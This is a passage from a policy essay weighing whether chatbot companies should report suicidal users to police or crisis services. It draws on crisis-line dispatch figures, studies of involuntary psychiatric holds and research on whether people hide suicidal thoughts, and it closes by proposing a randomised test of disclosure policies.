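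The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. Gaggle, the district's monitoring software, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If both statements are accurate, several hundred other alerts concerned real but less urgent problems.

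These numbers can't be applied directly to suicide alerts from a chatbot. Gaggle also looks for nudity and violence, and one group of false alarms in Lawrence came from a photography class. The numbers also rely on officials' judgements of the alerts, and a pupil whose alert they dismissed may have been in trouble. The records don't show how many suicidal students never triggered an alert.

The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, the state law that allows psychiatric evaluation without consent. That is about one for every seven alerts, but it doesn't show what share of the alerts were right. The law requires only a judgement that the person poses a risk, and no published follow-up shows what happened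 to those students.

RAND's researchers found some evidence of benefit in interviews with school staff and health care providers, who described cases in which the software had identified a student at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed, according to K-12 Dive. These reports are credible, and saving a single life justifies a lot of wasted staff time, but they come from people recalling successes, with no comparison group. RAND's full study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), says understanding of how these programmes work is limited. The Knight Institute, which has challenged school surveillance in court, cites an Associated Press finding that no independent research has confirmed the companies' claims to have saved thousands of lives.

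The alerts also create a privacy risk. According to Newsday, Gaggle's links to screenshots of flagged material work without a login for 72 hours, because a school's emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and have to respond quickly. A school district accidentally released some of these records to reporters. A chatbot company that had to alert thousands of local police forces or ambulance services would face the same choice between fast and secure access.

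Mandatory reporting can also remove the chance to correct a mistake, because a school that must report immediately has little reason to ask first what a child meant. One example concerns violence rather than suicide. In 2023 Tennessee passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That August, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl had made to friends in a school chat. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which he wants schools to treat as an early warning.

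A shortage of staff can have the same effect without any law. RAND's researchers wrote in Time that many schools automatically send suicide alerts straight to the local police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff are available to read them. In the worked example, human review raised the share of correct alerts from 8% to 59%. A school that skips this review passes the software's mistakes on to officers. A chatbot company with a strict reporting deadline and too few overnight reviewers would be under pressure to do the same.

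## Does sending police or an ambulance help?

An ambulance can clearly help someone who has already begun a suicide attempt. There is much weaker evidence that sending responders helps people who have described a plan but not acted on it, and holding them in hospital against their will may do more harm than good if doctors disagree about whether they need it. A reporting law would probably cover both groups, so its effect would depend on whom companies report and on what responders do when they arrive.

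Chatbot companies have little experience reporting suicidal users. American crisis lines have sent emergency responders to callers for many years, so their records are the best guide to what happens after a report.

### When a crisis line sends help

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres in the United States. Its counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation and assess the safety of anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires a counsellor who judges that someone is at imminent risk to first work with that person to find the least invasive step that would keep them safe, such as writing a safety plan or asking a relative to stay the night. Its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) adds that the counsellor must consider every available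 alternative before requesting emergency services.

If the person still can't or won't act to stay safe, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency help, with or without the person's consent. 988 counsellors therefore have a kind of reporting duty, but it comes from the network's own policy and normally applies only after they have tried to agree on another option with the person. Centres must then confirm that responders reached the person, and a supervisor reviews each dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the network dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised the policy in 2022 but changed little in practice.

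Most calls do not lead to police or an ambulance being sent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) compiles reports from 988 centres for 2019 to 2023, starting before the network adopted that number.

| | Local centres | National back-up centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |
| Caller agreed | 16,779 | 10,125 |
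| Caller did not agree | 16,402 | 7,281 |
| Responders could not find the person | 5,578 | 2,051 |

The 988 Lifeline states in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters, and chatters* that over half of dispatches happen with the caller's consent. In these figures, callers agreed to about 46% of dispatches, and the share is over half only if one leaves out the people whom responders never found.

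The centres counted their own calls, many chose whether to take part, and they may not all use "imminent risk" in the same way. The network's definition requires the counsellor to believe that the person wants to die, intends to and is able to. Drapeau acknowledges that two counsellors may judge the same call differently. In a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that ended in a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The centres' callers may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that whether emergency services are sent depends partly on who answers the call.

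*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) covers only callers whom counsellors considered at imminent risk. It draws on forms that 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in after each such call in 2012, 491 in all. The counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of the calls and with it on 19.1%. On 39.1%, they judged that the danger had eased enough during the conversation that no rescue was needed.

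That last number is a problem for any scheme in which a company sends its reports straight to a dispatcher. Trained counsellors talked to callers they believed to be at imminent risk, by their own understanding of the term, and in two cases out of five judged that talking had been enough. Gould and colleagues did not follow up with the callers, so some may have come to harm later. The decision to act without a caller's cooperation also seems to have depended on the counsellor. Volunteers did so on 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff, although the two groups may have handled different kinds of callers.

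### When somebody else makes the call

A report from a chatbot company would be more like a call from a worried relative than a call from the suicidal person. 988 centres treat these third-party calls differently. Between April and September 2021, according to Drapeau, 28.3% of third-party calls about someone at imminent risk ended in a dispatch without that person's consent and 16% in a dispatch with it. For all imminent-risk calls, the shares were about 26% each.

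*Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) examined 172 calls from people worried about someone else, as recorded by 30 counsellors at six centres. The counsellor or the caller contacted emergency services in 58.1% of them. This was more likely if an attempt was under way, if the person at risk planned to act within hours, or if the counsellor could not tell whether either was true. Reviewers reading chatbot conversations would often be unable to tell, so if they responded the same way, they would send help to many people because of missing information.

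Most of the third-party callers were relatives or friends. They could say whether the person had attempted suicide before or owned a gun, and some could wait with the person until help came. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* quotes the network's advice that counsellors should consider the source and validity of the caller's information. By that standard, a chatbot company's evidence is mixed. The company has the user's exact words, which a relative may misremember, but nobody there has met the user or knows whether they often talk like this.

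### Finding the person

CBS News reports that 988 counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace the call. Responders still failed to find the person in about 13% of the dispatches that Drapeau counted. They would probably fail more often with chatbot users, because there may be no phone call to trace, unless the user had shared their location.

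The simplest way to find out where a user is would be for someone to keep talking to them and ask. Crisis counsellors sometimes stay on the line until help arrives, so they can correct a wrong address and let the person know who is coming to the door. A company reviewer normally isn't part of the conversation. The chatbot could ask for the location instead, but it would have to explain why, and a user who fears the police may close the app.

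The company also needs to reach the right dispatcher. 988 centres must seek a formal agreement with their nearest 911 centre on how to work together. A chatbot company with users in every county would need thousands of such agreements, or a national desk that could route its reports.

### Who comes to the door

The dispatcher then decides whom to send. CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, describes sample guidance that sorts calls into four levels. Calls at the lowest three levels can go to 988. At the second and third levels, the dispatcher can send a mobile crisis team, usually made up of mental health workers who travel to the person. At the fourth level, which is for emergencies, the dispatcher sends the usual first responders, sometimes with a mobile crisis team.

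A report of imminent risk would presumably count as level four. Reporting only the gravest cases would spare most users a report, but the users still reported would be the ones to whom dispatchers are most likely to send police.

988 Lifeline (2024) describes the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response" in preventing suicide as well acknowledged, and elsewhere accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some people. It still requires dispatch as a last resort, partly on the grounds that people usually remain ambivalent about dying until the end, and that calling a suicide prevention service shows that ambivalence. This reasoning only partly applies to chatbots, because a user who confides in ChatGPT may be just as ambivalent but has not chosen to contact a suicide prevention service.

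988's figures count police and paramedics together, so they can't be used to work out how often officers calm or injure the people they visit. Comparing the results of police visits directly with those of mobile crisis teams would also be unfair. If dispatchers follow guidance like the sample above, the teams get the calmer cases and would have better results even if they were no better at the work. A fairer test would compare similar calls from hours when a team was on duty and hours when it was not.

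In a state with crisis counsellors, mobile teams and short-stay crisis centres, most people who contact the crisis service don't need a visit. NRI (2025), a research institute that works with state mental health agencies, describes one state where the contact centre resolved 78 of every 100 contacts itself. Many of those contacts would not have been about suicide, so the figure is more useful for judging how to reduce visits than for judging which responders work best.

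### From the doorstep to a hospital bed

What responders may do depends on the state. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, describe the procedure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh:

1. A relative, neighbour or other concerned person calls a public hotline. An official listens to the account and decides whether it justifies an examination, which happens in 84% of cases. Police officers and doctors can skip this step.
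2. Police take the person to a hospital emergency department.
3. A doctor has to examine the person within two hours, and also speaks to whoever made the report. The doctor need not be a psychiatrist.
4. If the doctor decides that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days.
5. For a longer stay, the hospital applies to a court. Hospitals did so in about half of the holds, and the court agreed to 73% of those requests.
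6. On release, almost everyone receives a referral to voluntary outpatient care.

A chatbot company would have difficulty following this procedure. The official may reject a report from someone who did not personally witness the behaviour or hear the threat, and it is unclear whether reading a chat log would count. The doctor would also want to speak to the reviewer within two hours of the person's arrival, which could be in the middle of the night.

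Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first examinations between June 2014 and the end of 2023, and doctors held the person in 78% of them. Other places have different rules for holds. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle, one of the researchers, explains that two doctors must agree to a hold in North Carolina, while a police officer in Florida can start a 72-hour hold. Florida has over 900 holds a year per 100,000 residents, compared with an estimated 357 in the United States as a whole and 8 in Trieste, an Italian city known for treating people in the community. A report about a user could therefore lead to very different outcomes depending on where the user lives.

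### Patients whom one doctor would hold and another would release

It is hard to tell whether holds help, because doctors try to hold the people in most danger. A higher death rate among those held might only mean that doctors had correctly judged who was most at risk. In Allegheny County, a simple comparison between held and released patients showed no significant difference in deaths, which could mean that holds do nothing, or help some people and harm others.

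Emanuel and colleagues made a better comparison by using the way emergency departments assign patients to doctors. A doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent one waiting, so chance largely decides which doctor a new patient sees. Lenient doctors held about 64% of the people they examined and strict ones about 93%. The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital on the same kind of shift but saw stricter or more lenient doctors. This let them estimate the effect of a hold on borderline patients, those whom some doctors would hold and others would release.

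For patients in these borderline cases, a hold raised the chance of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, or about one more death for every hundred patients held. It also raised the chance of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

Lost work and housing may explain some of the harm. Held patients earned about $1,100 less in the following quarter, a drop of nearly a fifth, and more of them went to a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. The researchers found no sign that a hold made people more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient treatment.

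The result applies only to borderline patients, who made up about 43% of those examined. The study left out children, people aged 65 and over, and anyone who had been examined for a hold before. Some patients had come in because they seemed dangerous to others, and the deaths include accidental overdoses. Doctors in Allegheny County hold an unusually large share of the people they see, possibly because of a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. The county's borderline patients may therefore be less ill than those elsewhere. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good.

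In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that chance assigns patients to doctors, and that doctors affect what happens to patients only by holding or releasing them. Researchers can partly check the first assumption, and here it held up reasonably well, because patients' age, sex, education and other recorded traits did not predict how strict their doctor was. The second is harder to defend, because nobody can test it directly. A doctor who releases more people may also be better at calming them or finding them an outpatient appointment, in which case some of the apparent harm of a hold would be the benefit of seeing that doctor. This problem is less serious because other doctors treat the patients once they reach the ward. On balance the finding is credible for this county, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

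The study also doesn't show whether the system as a whole saves lives. If doctors examined 100 people and held all 43 of the borderline cases, those holds would add about 0.4 deaths over three months, by the study's estimate. For holds to save lives overall, holding the clearest cases would have to prevent more deaths than that. It may well do so, but this method can't measure the effect because no doctor releases those patients for comparison.

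Another part of the study comes closer to testing the effect of a report. Chance also decides which official hears a caller's account, and some officials approved 73% of requests while others approved 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of bringing the person in for examination at all. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent charges. The estimates leaned towards harm but were too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

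### How recently the person made an attempt

A study of American veterans suggests that timing matters. Ross and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how hospitalisation affected the risk of a later suicide attempt. *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?* (Sahai-Siddiqui, 2025) reports that they analysed 196,610 visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics by veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide.

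The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day had a lower risk of another attempt over the next 12 months if they were hospitalised. Hospitalisation did not reduce the risk for those who had only suicidal thoughts, or who had made an attempt two to seven days earlier. These are averages, and HMP Global Learning Network reports an estimate that hospitalisation lowered the risk for 20% to 40% of patients and raised it for others.

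Ross and colleagues calculated that admitting only the patients likely to benefit could cut suicide attempts by 16% and hospital stays by 13%, according to U.S. Medicine's *No Benefit From Hospital Stay for Some Suicidal Veterans*. They projected these figures from past records and had not tested the rule on new patients.

Ross and colleagues could not rely on patients being assigned to doctors by chance, as they were in Pittsburgh. They adjusted for differences in the patients' records, but a doctor may admit someone because of a look or a hesitation that isn't in the record. If doctors admitted the most desperate patients because of such signs, hospital would look less helpful than it is. The study also covers hospital stays in general, while a police visit may lead to a stay that the patient refused. Its patients were veterans, who are not typical of chatbot users.

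Even so, the result is directly relevant to deciding when a chatbot should report a user. A user who writes that they have just attempted suicide resembles the veterans who benefited, while one with a plan for next month resembles the veterans who, on average, did not.

### The weeks after discharge

Suicide rates are very high just after people leave hospital. *Beyond risk*, a paper on hospitalising suicidal people, cites a meta-analysis of studies from around the world in which patients died by suicide at about 100 times the global average rate in the first three months after discharge. Among patients admitted for suicidal thoughts or attempts, the rate was about 200 times the average.

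*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) followed all 72,275 people who left involuntary psychiatric care in Sweden between 2010 and 2020. Over a typical follow-up of 4.4 years, 2,104 (2.9%) died by suicide. The risk was highest in the first month, when about one in 400 died by suicide, roughly 198 times the rate in the general population.

Such numbers can't prove that psychiatric hospitals drive patients to suicide, though people sometimes quote them as proof, because people who need involuntary care were already at far higher risk than the general population. In the first month after discharge, the suicide rate among people leaving involuntary care was almost the same as among psychiatric inpatients as a whole. Over five years it was 57% higher, but involuntary patients may have been more seriously ill from the start. Swedish law also allows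 involuntary care for people with a severe mental disorder who are not suicidal, so many of these patients had entered hospital for reasons other than suicide risk.

Studies of whole populations are also inconclusive. If hospitals prevent many suicides, closing psychiatric beds should lead to more suicides. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* describes older Danish and Swedish research in which suicides rose after closures, two Finnish studies that found no rise, and a Hong Kong study that found no overall link between the number of beds and suicide rates.

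Based on the Swedish figures, if a report leads to a hold, the most dangerous month may begin when the person goes home. By then the police, the dispatcher and the company will have finished with the case. If a reporting law ended the company's responsibility once it had made the call, the person would have to rely on whatever outpatient care they could find during that month.

### Attempts already in progress

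The case for sending urgent help is strongest once a suicide attempt has begun, because an ambulance crew can treat an injury or poisoning that a conversation can't. Researchers couldn't ethically withhold ambulances at random to measure how much they help, so the evidence comes from observational studies.

In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues monitored calls at 13 American crisis centres and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. According to Gould and colleagues, the centres were known to have sent emergency services to six of these callers, and another eight changed their minds. In the other 19 calls, the listeners observed nothing that reduced the danger. The network wrote its first policy on imminent risk partly in response to these findings.

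In ten of the 33 calls in the earlier study, according to Drapeau, counsellors did not start any emergency rescue although an attempt was in progress, which shows the risk of leaving everything to discretion. By 2012, with the policy in place, counsellors reported sending emergency services in 76 of 99 calls with an attempt in progress, and reducing the danger without them in another ten. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because outsiders listened to the earlier calls while counsellors described the later ones themselves. Neither study established how many callers survived.

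Seiden's follow-up of people stopped at a site in California also suggests that people whose attempts are interrupted usually don't go on to die by suicide. Emanuel and colleagues accept that supervision may protect people for a short time, since most people who die by suicide have planned it only briefly. A hold could therefore keep someone alive through a crisis but leave them worse off three months later.

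The evidence is much stronger for a duty to call an ambulance when a user says an attempt is under way than for a duty to report every stated plan. The narrower duty would not have covered Sophie Rottenberg's message in November, but it would have spared many people with distant or uncertain plans a visit that nobody has shown to help them.

### Asking a crisis line to make contact first

For users at imminent risk who have not begun an attempt, a company could report to a crisis line instead of a dispatcher. 988's policy already covers calls from third parties and requires centres to try to reach the person at risk directly. A counsellor would phone or message the user, ask questions a reviewer couldn't, and send help only if the conversation failed. Reporting to a dispatcher skips that conversation, which made rescue unnecessary in 39% of the calls Gould and colleagues studied.

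Having a counsellor call the user would take longer, and the user might not answer an unknown number. The counsellor would then have only the chat log to decide whether to send help, and this kind of uncertainty already makes dispatches more common. The company would also have to share the user's contact details without consent, although with a counsellor rather than an officer.

The volume of alerts is a greater obstacle. The 163 centres that reported data for April to September 2021 recorded 4,649 third-party calls about people at imminent risk, or about 25 a day in total. The hypothetical detection system in the previous section would produce around 14,000 alerts a day worldwide. If only a tenth of them concerned Americans, the centres would receive 1,400 a day, more than fifty times the 2021 rate.

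## Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

A reporting rule can only help users who still say they are suicidal. Those who keep quiet for fear of being reported don't get that help, and they also lose any benefit they were getting from the conversation.

A simple inequality describes the trade-off. It covers only people who are in danger and who would tell a chatbot so if there were no reporting rule. The rule costs more lives than it saves when

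*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *d* × *r*

- *s* is the share of these people who fall silent because of the rule.
- *b* is the benefit of confiding without any report, meaning the average drop in a person's chance of dying.
- *d* is the share of people still confiding whom the company detects and reports.
- *r* is the extra benefit of a report, after subtracting any harm the response does.

The left side is the loss among people who stop confiding, and the right side is the gain among those who continue. The rule causes more deaths than it prevents once *s* rises above *dr* / (*b* + *dr*). In the table, *d* is 72%, the share that the hypothetical detection system described earlier would catch. The values of *b* and *r* are invented.

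| Lives saved per 1,000 people who confide (*b*) | Extra lives saved per 1,000 people reported (*r*) | Share who must fall silent before the rule costs lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | Any |

Arguments about trust are mostly about how many people would stop confiding (*s*), but the benefit of confiding (*b*) and the benefit of reporting (*r*) matter just as much. When an attempt is under way, reporting probably helps a lot, so a rule limited to those cases could do more good than harm even if many people stopped confiding. Nobody has shown that reporting helps when a plan is weeks away. If it doesn't, and confiding does, then the rule is harmful if it stops anyone from confiding.

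The inequality leaves out false alarms, and including them would make the rule look worse. It also treats people who hold back as saying nothing, when people often hide only part of the truth. One woman interviewed for *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. A chatbot user who did the same would still get some of the benefit of talking, but the company could no longer tell that she was in danger.

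### What a user would lose by keeping quiet

If chatbots do little to help suicidal users, those users lose little when they stop confiding in them. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots offer someone who refuses outside help. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten referrals and then changed the subject.

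Every chatbot tested recommended outside help at first. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through almost all ten of the user's refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. The Claude models did, however, keep asking whether the user was safe. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

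The study measured only how chatbots behave, so it can't show which approach keeps users alive. It does suggest that someone who keeps confiding in a chatbot but refuses to contact a helpline will often get sympathy but little skilled persuasion, which is a reason not to assume that *b* is large.

Users report more benefit. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of the 107 participants for whom staying safe from urges to harm or kill themselves was a very important goal, 65 said AI helped with it often or almost every time. Participants whose chatbots suggested turning to a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted.

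But 54% of participants, and 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts, said a chatbot had normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The survey relied on people's memories of the past year and had no comparison group, so it can't give a value for *b*. Confiding may help most users but make things worse for some, for whom silence might be safer.

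If people stop confiding in chatbots, the harm also depends on whether they tell someone else. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. On average they were less willing to turn to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals. Willingness to use a chatbot correlated with willingness to use anonymous online sources, but not with willingness to approach friends, family or professionals.

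These are the stated intentions of a small group. But if anonymity attracts people to chatbots, a reporting rule would remove it, because the company would have to know who the user is. The lack of a correlation also gives no reason to expect that users who stop confiding in chatbots would go to a friend or a doctor instead.

### What people hide from anyone who might act

Therapy patients already face, or believe they face, something like a reporting rule. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization, which they thought might happen even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

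The patients really had concealed things, but the motives are their own later explanations. Everyone in the sample had hidden something, so the study doesn't show how common hiding is. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports that, in two large online samples, 37% and 38% of people who had been suicidal had withheld this from a clinician. Among those who had withheld suicidal thoughts or another serious problem, such as abuse, the most common reason was embarrassment. Repealing a reporting law would not end silence caused by embarrassment.

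People may be less embarrassed to confide in software than in a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of the thoughts may have passed by then, but probably not all. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (Miner, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people were more open about their symptoms with conversational software than with a human, but less willing to report binge drinking to it than on a plain questionnaire. If people do tell software what they hide from humans, a rule requiring humans to review those conversations could make them less open.

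The closest thing to a trial of a chatbot reporting rule is a study of phone surveys. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) followed American adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who answered short surveys three times a day for a month. If someone rated their active suicidal thoughts at three or more out of five, the research team would call them within 12 hours. If the caller judged the danger high and the participant refused to seek care, the team could send emergency services. The researchers explained all this to participants in advance.

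Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Most of those who had considered doing so did not want the researchers to contact them. About half feared a welfare check, and about a third feared an involuntary hold. But none of the 78 calls the researchers completed led to a police visit or a hospital stay.

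This behaviour is self-reported, and the situation resembles a chatbot rule. People typed into a phone, knew that certain answers would bring in a human, and adjusted their answers. But 59% would be a poor estimate of *s*, because some participants would have understated their thoughts without any rule, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. Hiding something once in a month is also different from no longer confiding at all. In an earlier study that Knorr and Ammerman cite, 22% of participants understated suicidal intent, which is closer than suicidal thoughts to what a chatbot company would report.

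Survey participants also lose nothing by hiding a suicidal thought, while chatbot users who hide a suicide plan get worse help. That should make chatbot users more honest than survey participants. But chatbot users can also stop using the chatbot, whereas the participants were paid up to $170 to take part.

### What people say they would want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies that a chatbot might give to someone who was thinking about suicide and partly wanted to act. Participants disagreed about connecting the user to a human straight away, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

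The researchers also scored how far each person preferred crisis resources and human contact to further conversation with the chatbot. The average was +1.30 for participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 for those with some. It was only +0.07 for participants with at least two markers of risk, so the people a reporting rule most needs to reach seem least keen on outside help. Participants were stating preferences about an imagined conversation. Resistance to a report could well be stronger, because a friendly handoff is much milder than a police visit.

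Participants' reasons for using AI suggest that alerting a relative might not avoid the problem. Of the participants, 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's, with nobody to look after him. But 62% used AI because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, which an alert to a relative or friend would do.

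*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) reports a randomised trial in which 562 pupils at three Californian high schools heard a recording of a visit to the doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Either promise made pupils more willing to disclose sensitive matters, including mental health problems (46.5%, against 39% with no promise).

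After hearing a promise of complete confidentiality, 72% of participants said they would return to that doctor, compared with 62% after a promise with exceptions and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality. A chatbot that clearly explained when it would tell someone might therefore lose fewer users than one that didn't. The trial is old, measured only what people said they would do after hearing a recording, and covered ordinary health care as well as crises. The ten-point gap between the two promises shows that exceptions can put people off, but it can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users would stop confiding under a reporting law.

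### What happened after states passed duty-to-warn laws

American states adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff* at different times, and some never did, so researchers can compare how death rates changed in states with and without such a duty. If the comparison is sound, the results are more relevant than any survey of intentions because they concern actual deaths.

*Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found that teenage suicides were about 9% higher in states with duty-to-warn laws, but found no such effect among adults. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) estimated that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 5%. Edwards suggests that patients who fear being reported may go without treatment that would have prevented violence.

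The suicide result is difficult to interpret because the laws concern threats to other people and usually did not apply to teenagers who threatened nobody. The laws could still have damaged teenagers' trust in therapists generally, but then it is odd that adults show no effect. Neither result directly measures whether patients became less open.

Researchers also disagree about which states have such a duty. Johnson, Persad and Sisti point out in *The Tarasoff Rule* (2014) that Edwards counts 33 states with a mandatory duty, while an earlier review counts only 27. Edwards includes states such as Alabama, where a court had only indicated that it would follow *Tarasoff* in a suitable case. Reclassifying a few states could change the estimates.

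Therapists may also have changed their behaviour more than patients did. In *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018) found 12.8% more suicides in states where psychiatrists, but not other doctors, could be liable for a patient's suicide. They suspect that some psychiatrists stopped taking high-risk patients. An effect that large is surprising, because many people who die by suicide are not seeing a psychiatrist. But if duty-to-warn laws also led therapists to avoid high-risk patients, Edwards's findings would be weak evidence about patients' trust. The equivalent for chatbots would be a company making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all.

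These studies make it plausible that a well-meant law can cause deaths. They don't estimate the effect for chatbots, and a therapist's duty to warn strangers is quite different from a company's duty to report a suicidal user.

### Users who would go on talking

Supporters of reporting can reply that many users would never hear of the rule, so it couldn't stop them from confiding. Even professionals misunderstand such rules. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's duty to protect.

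This defence is uncomfortable because it works only while the company doesn't explain its policy, and one widely shared story about a police visit could end it. People who don't know the rule can also fear it more than they would if they did. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor partly because she was studying away from her home state and didn't know the local reporting laws. Similarly, a chatbot law limited to suicide attempts in progress might silence people with passing suicidal thoughts if they believed it covered them too.

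Other users would confide in a chatbot even if they knew it could report them. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 41% of those who recalled suicidal thoughts did not admit to hiding or understating any of them, although the team had told them about the calls. Many people also call 988, although its counsellors can send emergency services without the caller's consent. Nobody knows how many more would call if 988 promised never to do this.

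Some people want others to know about their suicidal thoughts. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of 513 young Australians, about 30% said they had told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts because they were worried the thoughts wouldn't go away and wanted help. About 26% gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling one. Knorr and Ammerman asked people what would have made it easier to be honest. Of the 43 who gave a usable answer, three said that knowing the researchers would check on them had helped, while 23 wanted calls, welfare checks or hospital stays dropped or made optional.

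How a helper breaks a confidence can also affect trust. In research cited by Johnson and colleagues, therapists reported that warning others about a patient did the relationship no harm, or even improved it, when they had discussed the warning with the patient first, but damaged it when the warning came as a surprise. These were the therapists' own impressions, and the warnings concerned violence rather than suicide. Clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* also prepare people in advance, telling military clients at the outset that suicidal thoughts alone won't necessarily put them in hospital. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which tells users in advance, is closer to this approach than a silent report would be.

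### Moving to a chatbot that no company can see

A user who fears being reported can also switch to a different chatbot. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a suitable computer can download them and run the model at home. Nobody else sees these conversations, so nobody else can report them, and a law aimed at operators would not apply because no company is running the chatbot.

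A user who moved to an open-weight model would lose less than one who stopped confiding altogether, because the conversation would continue. The open-weight models that Nepal and colleagues tested all recommended outside help when the simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, and after a refusal they were not reliably more or less persistent than the major companies' flagship models. But a person who switched would lose human review, any alert to a trusted contact and any safety software that a company adds around its chatbot. People can also alter a downloaded model so that it no longer recommends help.

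Setting up a local model takes equipment and some patience, so most people in the middle of a crisis probably wouldn't do it. It is easier to open an account under a false name or use a small or foreign app that ignores the law. People who already live with suicidal thoughts and distrust the police have the most reason to prepare one of these options in advance. If they did, the large companies would record fewer alerts, and officials could mistake the drop for a success.

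### An experiment on disclosure

Writers on this subject have discussed privacy much more than they have measured its effects. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots acting as therapists. Of these, 61% discussed privacy or confidentiality, and only 11% used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews.

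A large chatbot company could run a direct test with adults who agree to take part in a study of safety policies. It would assign them at random to one of three groups and tell each group plainly what happens if they seem to be in imminent danger:

- The chatbot shows a helpline number and the company tells nobody.
- A crisis counsellor contacts the user.
- A counsellor contacts the user, and the company calls emergency services if that fails.

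The notices would have to be true, so the company would need counsellors ready before it started. An ethics board might allow the third group only after seeing results from the second.

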